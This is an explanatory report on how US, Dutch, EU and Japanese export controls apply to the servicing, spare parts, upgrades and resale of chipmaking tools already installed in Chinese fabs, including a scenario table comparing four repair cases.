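# Servicing, Upgrades and Remote Access: What Export Controls on Chipmaking Tools Do Not Reach

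## What happens to a chipmaking tool after it is sold, and who controls it?

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used them to keep the most advanced chipmaking tools, the machines factories use to make computer chips, away from China. They are concerned about military use and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, because AI developers need very large numbers of advanced chips. But chipmaking tools stay in use long after delivery. They need spare parts, new software and visits from engineers, their performance can be improved, and they may pass to new owners.

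### What the tools do

A fab, or chip factory, builds each chip in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. The *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, describes the cycle. Deposition tools lay a thin film on the wafer, and a light-sensitive coating goes on top. A lithography tool then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating through a mask, which works like a stencil. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and etching tools then remove the excess material with reactive gases, leaving the circuit. The fab repeats these steps for every layer, and a wafer can take up to six months to finish. Inspection and measurement tools check for defects and measure overlay, which is how accurately one printed layer sits on another. The lithography tool uses their readings to make corrections on later wafers.

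Few companies make such machines well. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, lists the six largest: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan. Chinese makers supplied only about a tenth, by value, of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments can therefore deny China a great deal of equipment by acting together, and more than any one of them could alone.

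Lithography matters most here because it sets the size of the smallest feature. The governing formula, the Rayleigh criterion, is short:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest feature a lithography tool can print is CD = k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ reflects optical and process refinements. DUV immersion lithography uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3, the smallest feature is roughly 43 nanometres. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and at an NA of 0.33 and the same k₁, the smallest feature is about 12 nanometres. ASML is the only company that makes EUV tools, and none has gone to a Chinese chipmaker.

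Many DUV immersion tools have gone to China. A fab can use them to make finer patterns by exposing a critical layer two, three or four times (multi-patterning). This is how SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was able to sell 7-nanometre-class chips in 2022 without EUV machines. (The figure names a generation of manufacturing process, not the size of any one feature.) SMIC's principal customer, the Chinese electronics company Huawei, puts such chips into AI processors. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describe this arrangement in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report that argues for tighter controls. They cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and that as few as a fifth of the chips may work.

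Much of the case for new controls relies on estimates of how many wafers China's imported tools could process. ASML shipped 129 immersion tools worldwide in 2024. If Chinese buyers took 70 per cent of them, which was their share of sales, China gained about 90 machines that year. A machine that handled 275 wafers an hour and never stopped would make 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of them are doubled or quadrupled. From these figures, the American Enterprise Institute concludes that one year's purchases could sustain several million wafers. But 90 machines running nonstop would make about 216 million passes, enough for a little over two million wafers at 100 passes each. The institute's estimate therefore holds only if simpler tools handle a good share of the steps, as they often do. It also assumes that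 every buyer made advanced chips and that the machines never stopped, even though they need regular maintenance.

### One machine, from the factory to its second owner

ASML assembles and tests each lithography tool at Veldhoven in the Netherlands, then takes it partly apart for shipping. In 2018 the largest model filled 20 trucks and three Boeing cargo aircraft, according to *Focus on the details*, an article by the logistics company DHL. ASML's engineers put the components back together in the cleanroom of the buyer's fab, a job that ASML compares in complexity to building a space shuttle.

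Toolmakers test a machine before shipment, which is called factory acceptance, and then run a similar set of tests in the buyer's fab, called site acceptance. *Upgrade Install and Relocation Engineer*, an ASML job advertisement, describes the task as calibrating and qualifying the machine on site through a fixed sequence of tests much like those already run in Veldhoven. Slides that ASML (2023) presented on one EUV model give a specification of only 1.1 nanometres for overlay between matched machines, and report the best results at the factory and at the customer's site separately.

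So there is a gap between delivery and working capacity, and in China it has at times been wide. Chinese chipmakers bought tools ahead of expected controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and of another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that these customers were struggling to absorb their purchases. CSIS infers from this that many tools were probably still awaiting installation. These tools had already crossed the border but still needed almost all the work that engineers do.

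Chipmakers want their machines to run around the clock. ASML's *Customer support* puts the cost of a stopped machine at thousands of euros a minute and the support workforce at around 10,000 people, who maintain machines, predict failures from diagnostic data, and deliver more than 99 per cent of requested parts within 24 hours. ASML can deliver parts that quickly only because it stores them near customers' machines, in warehouses that often have their own cleanrooms. This makes spare parts harder to control, because a part in a local warehouse may have entered the country long before anyone knew which fab would need it. The American Enterprise Institute reports that DUV immersion tools in China also need specialised scheduled maintenance about every six months, which ASML itself often does on site.

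The tool could not print the finest patterns without software that controls it and turns inspection data into corrections for each exposure. ASML runs a secure online portal where customers find current documentation, training courses and software tools to download, so a fab can get some of what it needs after the sale without a physical shipment.

Upgrades make a tool better than it was, while maintenance only restores it. ASML sells field upgrade packages that turn older systems into improved models with better output, patterning or overlay. In 2025, it began shipping one EUV model at its full rate of 220 wafers an hour, then brought machines already in fabs up to the same specification. Such changes are routine, and DHL's article said ASML managed about 6,000 engineering changes a year, many of them for machines that had been in service for years. This creates a difficulty for regulators,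 because a machine may no longer match the one a government assessed when it granted a licence five years earlier.

Toolmakers also sell expertise. Their specialists compare a fab's results with those of other customers, look for lost productivity and train its staff. ASML has training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan where customers' engineers learn to troubleshoot and maintain the tools. Before October 2022, such process support could be extensive in China, and industry sources told CSIS that toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients or with them. As of November 2024, toolmakers could still legally support Chinese production of older kinds of chips.

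The last stage is resale, which can come many years after the first sale. About 95 per cent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. An owner with a surplus machine can sell it directly to another chipmaker or back to ASML. *Three decades of PAS 5500*, published by ASML, describes both options for a model from the early 1990s. The choice matters to the next owner because only a machine refurbished by ASML comes with guaranteed specifications and a full warranty. ASML's *Refurbished systems* now also lists early machines from the NXT line, which includes its immersion tools. ASML sold 27 used systems in 2025, against 300 new ones, but these figures exclude machines that owners sold to one another.

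Keeping the oldest machines working is hard even for the company that designed them. To support the PAS 5500 until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer some components, partly because the engineers who know the machine are retiring. An outsider would face the same problems without ASML's archive. Still, the PAS 5500 is evidence that a determined owner and a willing supplier can keep a tool running well past thirty years.

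ASML (2026) reported sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, of which €8.2 billion, a quarter, came from servicing and upgrading the installed base, meaning the tools already in customers' fabs. The fab owns the machine and decides what to print with it, but the maker holds most of the parts, software and experience needed to keep it performing well. The maker, and any government that can give it orders, therefore keeps some control over the tool after the sale.

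### The legal vocabulary

The American rules are mainly in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR control *items*, which are physical goods, software and technical information such as design drawings or repair procedures. Labour itself is not an item, so the EAR generally apply to a service visit because of what the engineer brings or discloses, or under separate rules about who the engineer is.

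American export controls can apply to three kinds of movement. Cymer, a company in California, makes light sources for ASML's lithography tools. When Cymer ships one to the Netherlands, it leaves the United States, which is an *export*. If ASML later sends the same unit to Shanghai as a spare, the unit moves from one foreign country to another, which is a *reexport*. If the Shanghai fab passes it to a fab in Wuhan, or puts it to a different use, that is a *transfer within a country*, and American law can apply even though the unit has not crossed a border. Sending controlled software or technical information over a network can also be an export or reexport.

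A *licence* is the government's permission for such a movement. BIS decides applications under stated policies. The strictest common policy is a presumption of denial, which means officials start out expecting to refuse.

An item made outside the United States can also fall under the EAR, under two rules. The *de minimis rule* covers the whole item if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. For China the share is usually 25 per cent, but BIS has set it at zero for certain advanced tools, so a single American component can be enough. The *foreign direct product rule* covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and it can apply even when the finished product has no American parts. Both rules matter a good deal for ASML, whose machines are Dutch but contain important American subsystems.

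Whether an item under the EAR needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A *countrywide control* applies to every buyer in a country. The *Entity List* names particular organisations, and exports to them need a licence that BIS usually refuses. BIS added SMIC in December 2020, but according to CSIS the ban covered items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Very little equipment fits that description, because the same immersion tool can print a 28-nanometre chip or, with enough repeated exposures, a 7-nanometre one. A sister company that is not on the list may also be able to buy what SMIC cannot.

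An *end-use control* tries to deal with this by requiring a licence for any item, however ordinary, that the exporter knows will go into a forbidden activity, such as making advanced chips in China. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows, which is often only the buyer's account of what happens inside the fab. Finally, a *US-person control* limits what American citizens, permanent residents and companies may do to help certain foreign activities, even when no American item is involved. It comes closest of these controls to regulating work itself, but it does not bind a Dutch engineer working for a Dutch company.

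### How the controls grew, 2019 to 2026

The first step came in July 2019, when the US government persuaded the Dutch government to cancel the licence for one EUV tool that SMIC had ordered, according to CSIS, which cites Reuters reporting. No EUV exports to China have followed.

In October 2022 BIS went much further, combining countrywide controls on certain tools with an end-use control on advanced Chinese fabs and a US-person control on support for them. This created a commercial problem, because Dutch and Japanese companies could supply some of what American companies no longer could. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an informal agreement on lithography tools above certain performance levels, but they have never published the details. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands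 did the same for its more advanced immersion tools in September.

In October 2023, BIS widened its rules and set the de minimis share at zero for some immersion tools bound for advanced fabs. In December 2024, it extended controls to many more tools, created a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment and added about 140 names to the Entity List. It also restricted software that could reconfigure DUV tools for multi-patterning, an early sign that Washington had begun to consider what happens to a machine after delivery. BIS exempted Dutch and Japanese exports from the new foreign direct product rule, on the understanding that both countries would run their own controls.

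The Dutch rules caught up in stages. According to ASML, they reached older immersion tools in September 2024 and certain measurement and inspection systems in January 2025, though the American Enterprise Institute dates both steps to September 2024. In November 2025 the European Union added some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion lithography, to its common list, so exporting the equipment they cover from any member state now requires a licence. The American Enterprise Institute says the delays gave Chinese chipmakers about two years to stockpile tools. That fits ASML's sales figures, which show that China accounted for more than a third of its revenue in 2024. The tools bought in that period are now a large part of China's installed base, and a ban on new sales does not remove them.

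In 2026 Congress considered the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would restrict servicing as well as sales. On 8 December the negotiated text of the annual defence bill included it along with two bills about chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. As of 9 December none of the three was law. The text still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

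### Where the shipment ends and the problem begins

Most of these controls apply to shipments. An official can ask what is being shipped, where it is going and who ordered it, and can block the export. But a lithography tool becomes more useful over years of calibration, repair, new software and advice, much of it from people and warehouses already in the country where the tool is installed. Existing law covers this later help only in part, with three main gaps.

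Export controls may not clearly cover the servicing, upgrading or remote access of a chipmaking tool after it is sold. A government that would refuse to license a new machine today may have no clear power to stop a foreign engineer from repairing an identical one that arrived in 2021. A tool that lawfully left the factory at one level of performance can later reach a higher one through parts and software that nobody considered when the licence was granted. An engineer in another country can also diagnose or adjust a tool over a network, and it is uncertain whether this counts as an export.

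## When does US law reach the servicing of a tool already in China?

The EAR contain no general rule on servicing. When companies asked about services during a revision of the definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) replied that the EAR "do not control services as such", and it added the explanation to its FAQs. A circuit board, piece of software or calibration procedure supplied with a repair to civilian equipment may need a licence, but the work itself does not. The State Department's separate rules on arms exports do cover services directly related to weapons.

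The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named two exceptions, section 744.6 of the EAR, which limits what US persons may do in support of certain activities, and General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to service an item they know is connected with an export violation. In 2016, the limits on services in section 744.6 concerned missiles and chemical and biological weapons. BIS extended the section to Chinese chip production in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

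### Spare parts

Every item of US origin stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) wherever it is and whoever owns it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. An item subject to the EAR is under BIS jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence.

A part that stays in China can need a US licence only if its end user or end use changes. When a toolmaker sends an American-made part from its warehouse in China to a fab there, the end user changes, so the rules on transfers within a country apply. But if the fab has already bought the part and stored it for the same machine, installing it changes neither the user nor the use, so BIS has nothing to license. A fab that has stockpiled spares can therefore keep its machines running for some time without any new transaction that US law covers.

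A change of use is harder to see than a change of owner. A fab might buy American tools to make 28-nanometre chips and later use them to make 7-nanometre chips in the same building. In 2016 exporters objected that such changes were beyond their knowledge or control. BIS answered that a licence covers the end use in the application, not every other use in the same country. It also added a standard condition to its licences that bars later transfer of the item to a user or use that would itself need permission. The condition does not cover tools and parts that went to China without a licence because none was needed at the time, though the EAR's general rules on transfers still apply to those subject to the EAR.

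Licence requirements ordinarily come from the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items entry by entry. An item needs a licence for China if its entry lists a reason for control that applies to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved the most sensitive tools into two main entries, 3B001 and 3B002, and revised the matching entries for software and technology. These entries cover some components as well as whole machines. Many other parts have no entry. BIS classes them as "EAR99", and they can usually go to an ordinary Chinese fab without a licence.

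The US government regards this coverage as incomplete. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for closing loopholes in the controls on sub-systems for chipmaking tools. BIS planned to carry out the plan's export provisions by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

A part that needs a licence under the list may still qualify for a *licence exception*, which is standing permission for a category of transactions. One exception covers servicing and replacement parts, and another, called TSU, covers operating instructions and software updates, among other things. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, as they stood on 28 November 2026, the exceptions apply in principle only to the control list and the rules on foreign-made items, and generally not to the controls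 on end users and end uses. The same replacement part can therefore go to one Chinese fab under an exception but need a licence to go to another.

### Know-how

Technical information is an item, so a repair manual can need a licence just as a laser can. Some entries on the control list cover technology for the "use" of a product, which the EAR define as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. BIS states in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that information must meet all six attributes to be "use" technology. An entry that controls only "use" technology therefore does not cover a document that explains how to install, operate and repair a machine but not how to overhaul or refurbish it.

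In the EAR's controls on supercomputers in China, BIS lists the same six activities with "or", so help with any one of them is enough to trigger the controls. The rule for "use" technology is narrower because its definition joins the six with "and", and BIS has not changed that word.

The EAR's general definition of technology narrows this gap by listing installation, maintenance and repair separately. A US-origin repair manual is therefore subject to the EAR even when it is not "use" technology, and a control on every item subject to the EAR still covers it. The definition of "use" matters mainly at fabs where only the control list applies, in practice those making older kinds of chips.

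A more important limit concerns knowledge that an engineer uses but does not share. Under the EAR, a *release* of technology occurs when a foreign person learns it by inspecting something or through a spoken or written exchange. In guidance current in June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a company that wants to send an engineer to repair equipment using techniques that go beyond the customer's manuals, without passing those techniques on. BIS says this is not a release and needs no licence, as long as the circumstances stay within what exception TSU permits.

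In an earlier version of the same guidance, from the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, "release" included applying abroad personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States, so an American engineer could release technology simply by using what she knew. For the 2016 revision, BIS first proposed keeping this provision only for cases where the work reveals technology to foreigners. It then dropped the paragraph because its rules on inspection and on spoken or written exchanges already covered those cases.

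This is reasonable if the purpose is to stop a fab from learning how to service its own machine, since it learns very little from a repair that no one explains. But it is poorly suited to limiting how many advanced chips the fab makes this year, because an experienced engineer can restore a stopped machine to full output without disclosing anything. Customer staff may even be in the room, because BIS said in 2016 that merely seeing equipment does not necessarily reveal technology.

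Training differs because its purpose is to pass on knowledge. A toolmaker may train a customer's engineers under TSU if the course is its normal one and keeps to the manuals and standard instructions for the exported machine. More advanced training needs its own authorisation. These rules apply wherever the course takes place, because the export happens when and where the engineers acquire the knowledge.

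Nor can a foreign toolmaker escape these rules by rewriting an American manual. US technology keeps its origin when someone redraws it or combines it with other material abroad, and maintenance instructions based on it remain subject to the EAR unless the American share is below the de minimis level. Software has a similar rule. The 25 per cent allowance can cover American software that ships with a foreign machine, but not American software that goes separately, as an update would. (Software sent over a network, and the electronic keys that unlock it, raise further questions that belong with remote access.)

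### Listed companies and foreign-made parts

The Entity List applies on top of other controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its overview that an exporter has to satisfy every control that covers a company. Most entries cover a far wider range of goods than the control list does, often everything subject to the EAR, down to ordinary components. But the Entity List is still a control on items, so it does not prevent a Dutch company from sending a Dutch engineer to a listed fab if the engineer brings nothing subject to the EAR. Separate ownership rules determine whether a listing extends to a company's subsidiaries.

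In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the list much stricter for some of these organisations by marking their entries "Footnote 5" (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). For companies with that mark, a foreign direct product rule covers a wide range of chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world. A second rule covers the most advanced tools going to any buyer in China. In the current text, the Footnote 5 rule also applies to fabs that make advanced logic or DRAM memory chips, whether or not BIS has listed them.

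Both rules contain a broad test, which equipment meets if it contains even one chip from a plant where an essential machine is itself the product of certain American technology or software. Almost every fab in the world has such machines, so almost any tool or module with electronics meets the test. The item must also fit one of the listed entries for chipmaking equipment. The rules do not cover a Dutch bracket with no electronics or a general-purpose part with no entry. They also apply only to commodities, not to foreign software or technical information, though other parts of the EAR can sometimes cover those.

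BIS exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, and for those countries the exemption matters more than the breadth of these rules. An ASML module that is subject to the EAR because of a chip inside it can still leave Veldhoven without an American licence.

The zero de minimis rule for certain immersion lithography tools similarly does not apply if the country that first exported the tool has put that kind of tool on its own control list. BIS records that both Japan and the Netherlands had done so by 9 September 2024. Since that date, a single American component has no longer been enough under this rule to make a newly exported Dutch tool of this kind subject to the EAR.

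It is unclear whether ASML still needs an American licence to ship the most advanced tools to an advanced fab. The exemption removes a licence requirement for these tools in part 742 of the EAR, but the foreign direct product rule still makes them subject to the EAR. Section 744.23 requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR that is going to an advanced fab, and it has no matching exclusion for allied exports, so a lawyer could argue from the wording that ASML needs one. The purpose of the exemption suggests it does not, since BIS would gain little by leaving these exports to the Dutch government in one section and controlling them in another.

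### Advanced fabs and Chinese toolmakers

The most important provision for parts is Section 744.23, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It applies if an exporter knows that an item subject to the EAR will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes "advanced-node" chips. Under the definition in BIS's glossary, these include logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, NAND flash memory with 128 or more layers, and DRAM that meets separate thresholds, which BIS revised in December 2024.

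At such a facility the requirement covers *any* item subject to the EAR. Even an ordinary valve needs a licence if it is of US origin and will go into a tool that makes advanced chips. The same goes for a technician's diagnostic laptop and for a repair manual that falls short of "use" technology. No licence exception is available, not even TSU or the exception for replacement parts. BIS starts from a presumption of denial for Chinese companies, but it presumes approval for a fab whose owner has its headquarters in the United States or an allied country.

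If the exporter does not know whether a fab makes advanced chips, BIS still requires a licence, but only for the chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology in the control list's electronics category. The exporter can still ship a general-purpose pump to such a fab. The definition of "use" also matters again here, because a document needs a licence only if it fits an entry on the list.

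The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews an application case by case, instead of presuming denial, if a foreign-made item that needs no licence under the section performs the same function. An American supplier can therefore argue that refusal would only send the sale to a Dutch or Japanese competitor. In January 2026, BIS added another case-by-case policy to the section but kept the presumption of denial in its wider licensing policy for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

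A separate paragraph deals with Chinese toolmakers, which have become more important as foreign suppliers leave. It requires a licence for items on the control list that will help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment or its components in China. This could stop a Chinese workshop from buying a listed American machine to copy foreign spare parts. The paragraph does not cover EAR99 goods, and some licence exceptions can apply. Repairing a finished tool is normally neither development nor production, so the paragraph does not cover a Chinese company that services imported machines unless it also makes equipment or parts.

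BIS can act against a particular buyer faster than it can rewrite the regulations, by notifying a company individually that it needs a licence to supply a specific item to a specific user. The notice can be oral if a written one follows within two working days. This lets officials stop a shipment of spares that no published rule clearly covers. But the power in section 744.23 again covers only items subject to the EAR, so it provides no basis for a notice to a Dutch company about a wholly Dutch part.

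### American people and companies

Since October 2022, section 744.6 has also restricted what US persons can do with items that are *not* subject to the EAR. The current text is *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations. A US person needs a licence to ship, transfer or service such an item if they know it will help to produce chips at an advanced fab with a Chinese owner. Servicing includes installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing. Any one of these requires a licence, and no licence exception applies.

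This is the only US rule that restricts work on a lawfully sold Dutch or Japanese lithography tool based directly on who does the work, so its limits are important.

The term "US person" also covers anyone physically in the United States and the foreign branches of American companies, but not a subsidiary that such a company has incorporated in Shanghai. In October 2023 BIS removed the licence requirement under the chip provisions for Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country, such as the Netherlands or Japan. The exemption does not apply if a Chinese company is the employer's majority owner. An American engineer employed by ASML can therefore service an ASML tool at an advanced Chinese fab without breaking section 744.6.

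The exclusion covers only individuals. If Lam Research or a small American repair company accepts the same job, the company needs a licence even though its employee does not. An American engineer who works directly for the Chinese fab also needs one. BIS gives the example of a freelancer whose work for an allied company is exempt but whose work for another employer is not. The exclusion favours allied toolmakers over American ones, probably because allied companies are already subject to their own governments' export controls and would otherwise have had to remove every American from their Chinese business.

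The limitation to items "not subject to the EAR" creates another gap. An American etching tool is always subject to the EAR, so the provision on servicing does not cover it. BIS may have assumed that its controls on items would cover such work, and usually they will, because repairs need parts, software or documents. But if an American company's engineer adjusted a lawfully exported American tool at an advanced fab without bringing anything subject to the EAR or explaining anything, sections 744.23 and 744.6 would not clearly require a licence. The provision's opening words could support the argument that a licence is required, since they mention servicing associated with an end use or end user, but the paragraph on scope limits the provision to servicing items that are not subject to the EAR.

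Process advice can also fall outside the controls, because BIS excludes activities that are not directly related to providing or servicing specific items for advanced chip production. An American consultant who advised a Chinese fab on how to organise production, without working on any particular machine, would seem to fall within this exclusion. Any technical information the consultant disclosed might still need a licence as an item.

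The rule is much weaker at mature fabs. One provision applies to the most sensitive kinds of tools anywhere in China, whatever chips they make, but BIS removed servicing and installation from it except at advanced fabs. An American company can therefore repair a Dutch immersion tool without a licence at a fab it knows makes only 28-nanometre chips, but it would need one to ship an equivalent new tool there. If the company does not know what the fab makes, it may need a licence for servicing too. BIS expects it to check public information, market data and the customer's statements about end use.

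The legal basis for these controls is narrower than a reader of the rule might expect. Congress set out the power of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) over people in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When BIS put the act into effect, it listed the activities of US persons that the president was to control. The list covers activities connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, missiles, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence. Congress broadened the last category in December 2022 to include foreign military and security services, but the list still does not include chipmaking.

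BIS made this connection by informing US persons that help with advanced chip production "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. The argument has some force for the most advanced chips, which can go into the supercomputers that weapons designers use, but it is weaker for a fab that makes controllers for cars and washing machines. BIS would therefore face a more serious legal challenge if it extended the present rule to all servicing in China. The act gives BIS even less legal basis for restricting foreign engineers. The EAR cover the activities of foreigners, as distinct from the items they handle, mainly where BIS has issued an order against someone or where General Prohibition Ten applies.

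### Machines that moved unlawfully

General Prohibition Ten is the rule in the EAR that most clearly applies to foreign labour. Under it, no one, including a Dutch engineer in Wuhan, may sell, move, store, use "or otherwise service" an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. There are no licence exceptions.

Suppose a mature fab lawfully receives an American deposition tool, then sells it to an advanced fab without the licence that section 744.23 requires. A technician who knows about this violation may not repair the tool, whatever the technician's nationality and wherever the spare part comes from. The prohibition can also cover only part of a machine. If a Dutch tool contains a US-origin light source that reached the fab unlawfully, knowingly servicing that light source is itself a violation.

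But the prohibition has three conditions, and servicing most of China's imported tools does not meet all of them. The item must be subject to the EAR, which many Dutch and Japanese machines are not. A violation must have occurred or be expected, but Chinese fabs bought most of their tools lawfully. The person doing the work must also know of the violation, which under the EAR includes being aware that it is highly probable. A toolmaker with detailed service records might know that a machine has moved, while an outside contractor who was not involved in the original sale might not.

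On a broader reading, a mature fab that starts to make advanced chips on American tools changes their end use, which counts as a transfer and requires a licence. If the fab went ahead without one, anyone who knowingly serviced those tools would violate General Prohibition Ten. This reading follows from the definitions and is supported by BIS's insistence in 2016 that a new end use is a material change. It would turn a rule about smuggled or diverted machines into a partial servicing ban at converted fabs, though the ban still would not cover a machine that had been outside the EAR from the beginning.

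Enforcement has so far mainly concerned goods. In *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, James Payne and Sudarsanan Sivakumar, lawyers at Centre Law Group, report that BIS increasingly examines servicing, software support and help from US persons. Their main example, however, is a settlement in which Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over exports or reexports of equipment linked to China. The settlement is evidence of how BIS treats shipments, but it does not establish how far the agency could go against a repair in which no controlled item moved.

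### One repair, four engineers

Suppose a part fails in a lithography tool that ASML made in the Netherlands and sold lawfully to a Chinese-owned fab in 2021. The machine as a whole is not subject to the EAR, no violation has occurred, and the fab is not on the Entity List. Whether US law applies to the repair depends on who does it, what they bring and what the fab makes.

| Who does the repair | At an advanced fab | At a fab known to make only mature chips |
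|---|---|---|
| (a) American engineer with a Dutch part | Section 744.6: a US service company needs a licence, and so does an American whom the fab employs. An American on ASML's staff does not. | No licence for the repair. A US person may need one to ship certain advanced components. |
| (b) Dutch engineer with a US-origin part | Section 744.23: a licence for the part, with no exceptions and a presumption of denial. | The control list decides. Many parts need no licence or qualify for an exception. |
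| (c) Dutch engineer with a Dutch part | Usually no US licence. Dutch law decides. | Usually no US licence. Dutch law decides. |
| (d) Chinese contractor with a part already in China | Section 744.23 if the part is subject to the EAR and changes user or use. Otherwise no US licence. | The control list may apply if such a part changes user or use. Otherwise no US licence. |

Whether the American engineer needs a licence can depend on her employer, even if the work, the machine and the part are the same. If she brought an American part, the rules for the Dutch engineer's American part would also apply to it, whoever employed her.

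US control is clearest when a Dutch engineer needs an American part to service a tool. His own work is outside US law, but he cannot finish it without the part. Some parts of an ASML machine, including Cymer's light sources, have no quick substitute, so US power over the servicing of Dutch tools at advanced fabs depends largely on such parts. That power weakens whenever ASML or a Chinese supplier can provide an alternative that is not subject to the EAR.

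If the replacement part is wholly Dutch, US law does not reach the visit. A Dutch module that contains a chip may be subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule. In that case, the allied exemption is probably what keeps ASML from needing a US licence, subject to the uncertainty about advanced fabs already described. BIS could withdraw that exemption by changing its own regulations. It could then control many Dutch spare parts, but it would still have no authority over a Dutch engineer who only needed to recalibrate the machine.

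Whether the Chinese contractor needs an American licence depends on the part's history. Using an American part from the fab's own stockroom involves no new transfer if the part was bought for this machine and this use. Buying the same part from a dealer in another city is a transfer, and it needs a licence if the part is for an advanced fab. If the part is Dutch and outside the EAR, the contractor can buy it from anyone in China without American permission.

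Even where the contractor needs a licence, BIS may have trouble finding out whether it worked without one. BIS's checks abroad must be consistent, as far as possible, with the host country's laws, so it depends heavily on Chinese cooperation. It has more influence over companies that do business outside China. In January 2026 BIS fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million after its Shanghai affiliate admitted causing the illegal transfer of about $2.8 million of items subject to the EAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *Semiconductors*. A contractor with no assets or customers outside China has much less to lose from a fine. BIS could put it on the Entity List, which would make American parts harder for it to buy, but the contractor could keep working with parts already in China or parts that were never subject to the EAR.

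If the US put the fab on the Entity List, the American part would normally need a licence even if the fab made only mature chips. So would an American part that a Chinese dealer sold to the fab. The listing would not stop the Dutch engineer from bringing a Dutch part that is outside the EAR, and only the Dutch government or ASML could prevent that visit.

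## What do Dutch, EU and Japanese rules say about servicing?

European and Dutch law together determine whether the Dutch government could stop an ASML engineer from visiting a Chinese fab. A service job can involve spare parts, software, technical information and labour. The rules require licences for many of the parts, programs and documents that go into advanced tools. They also define repair work as something a government can control, but they control it only when weapons are involved.

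### Technical assistance in EU law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. It applies directly in every member state, though national authorities issue the licences. Anything listed in Annex I needs a licence to leave the Union. Sending listed software or technology electronically counts as an export, and so does describing listed technology over the telephone.

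Article 2 defines technical assistance as technical support of any kind, including help with repairing, testing or maintaining a product. Advice and training count as well as hands-on work. An ASML engineer who flies to Wuhan to service a tool provides technical assistance, and so does ASML when it trains visiting Chinese engineers in Veldhoven. A Chinese engineer working in China for ASML's subsidiary there probably does not, because help given from outside the Union counts only if the provider lives or is established in a member state.

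The duty to get a licence is much narrower than the definition. Article 8 requires a licence only if the tool is listed in Annex I and the authorities have told the provider that the tool is or may be intended for one of three uses: weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or parts for illegally exported military goods. A provider who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

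A fab that makes AI processors for commercial data centres does not fit any of these uses, however advanced its chips are. Military end use comes closest, because it includes equipment for producing items on a military list. But the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, and it is debatable whether that qualifies, because the regulation defines an embargo as one imposed by a formal decision or common position. Even if it does, officials would need to connect the tool to military goods.

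Article 8 also exempts the minimum assistance necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that has an export licence. The rule therefore does not cover ordinary repair of a licensed tool, both because there is no weapons use and because the exemption applies. The exemption does not cover a tool that left the Netherlands in 2021 without needing a licence, but its owner needs the exemption only if one of the three uses is involved.

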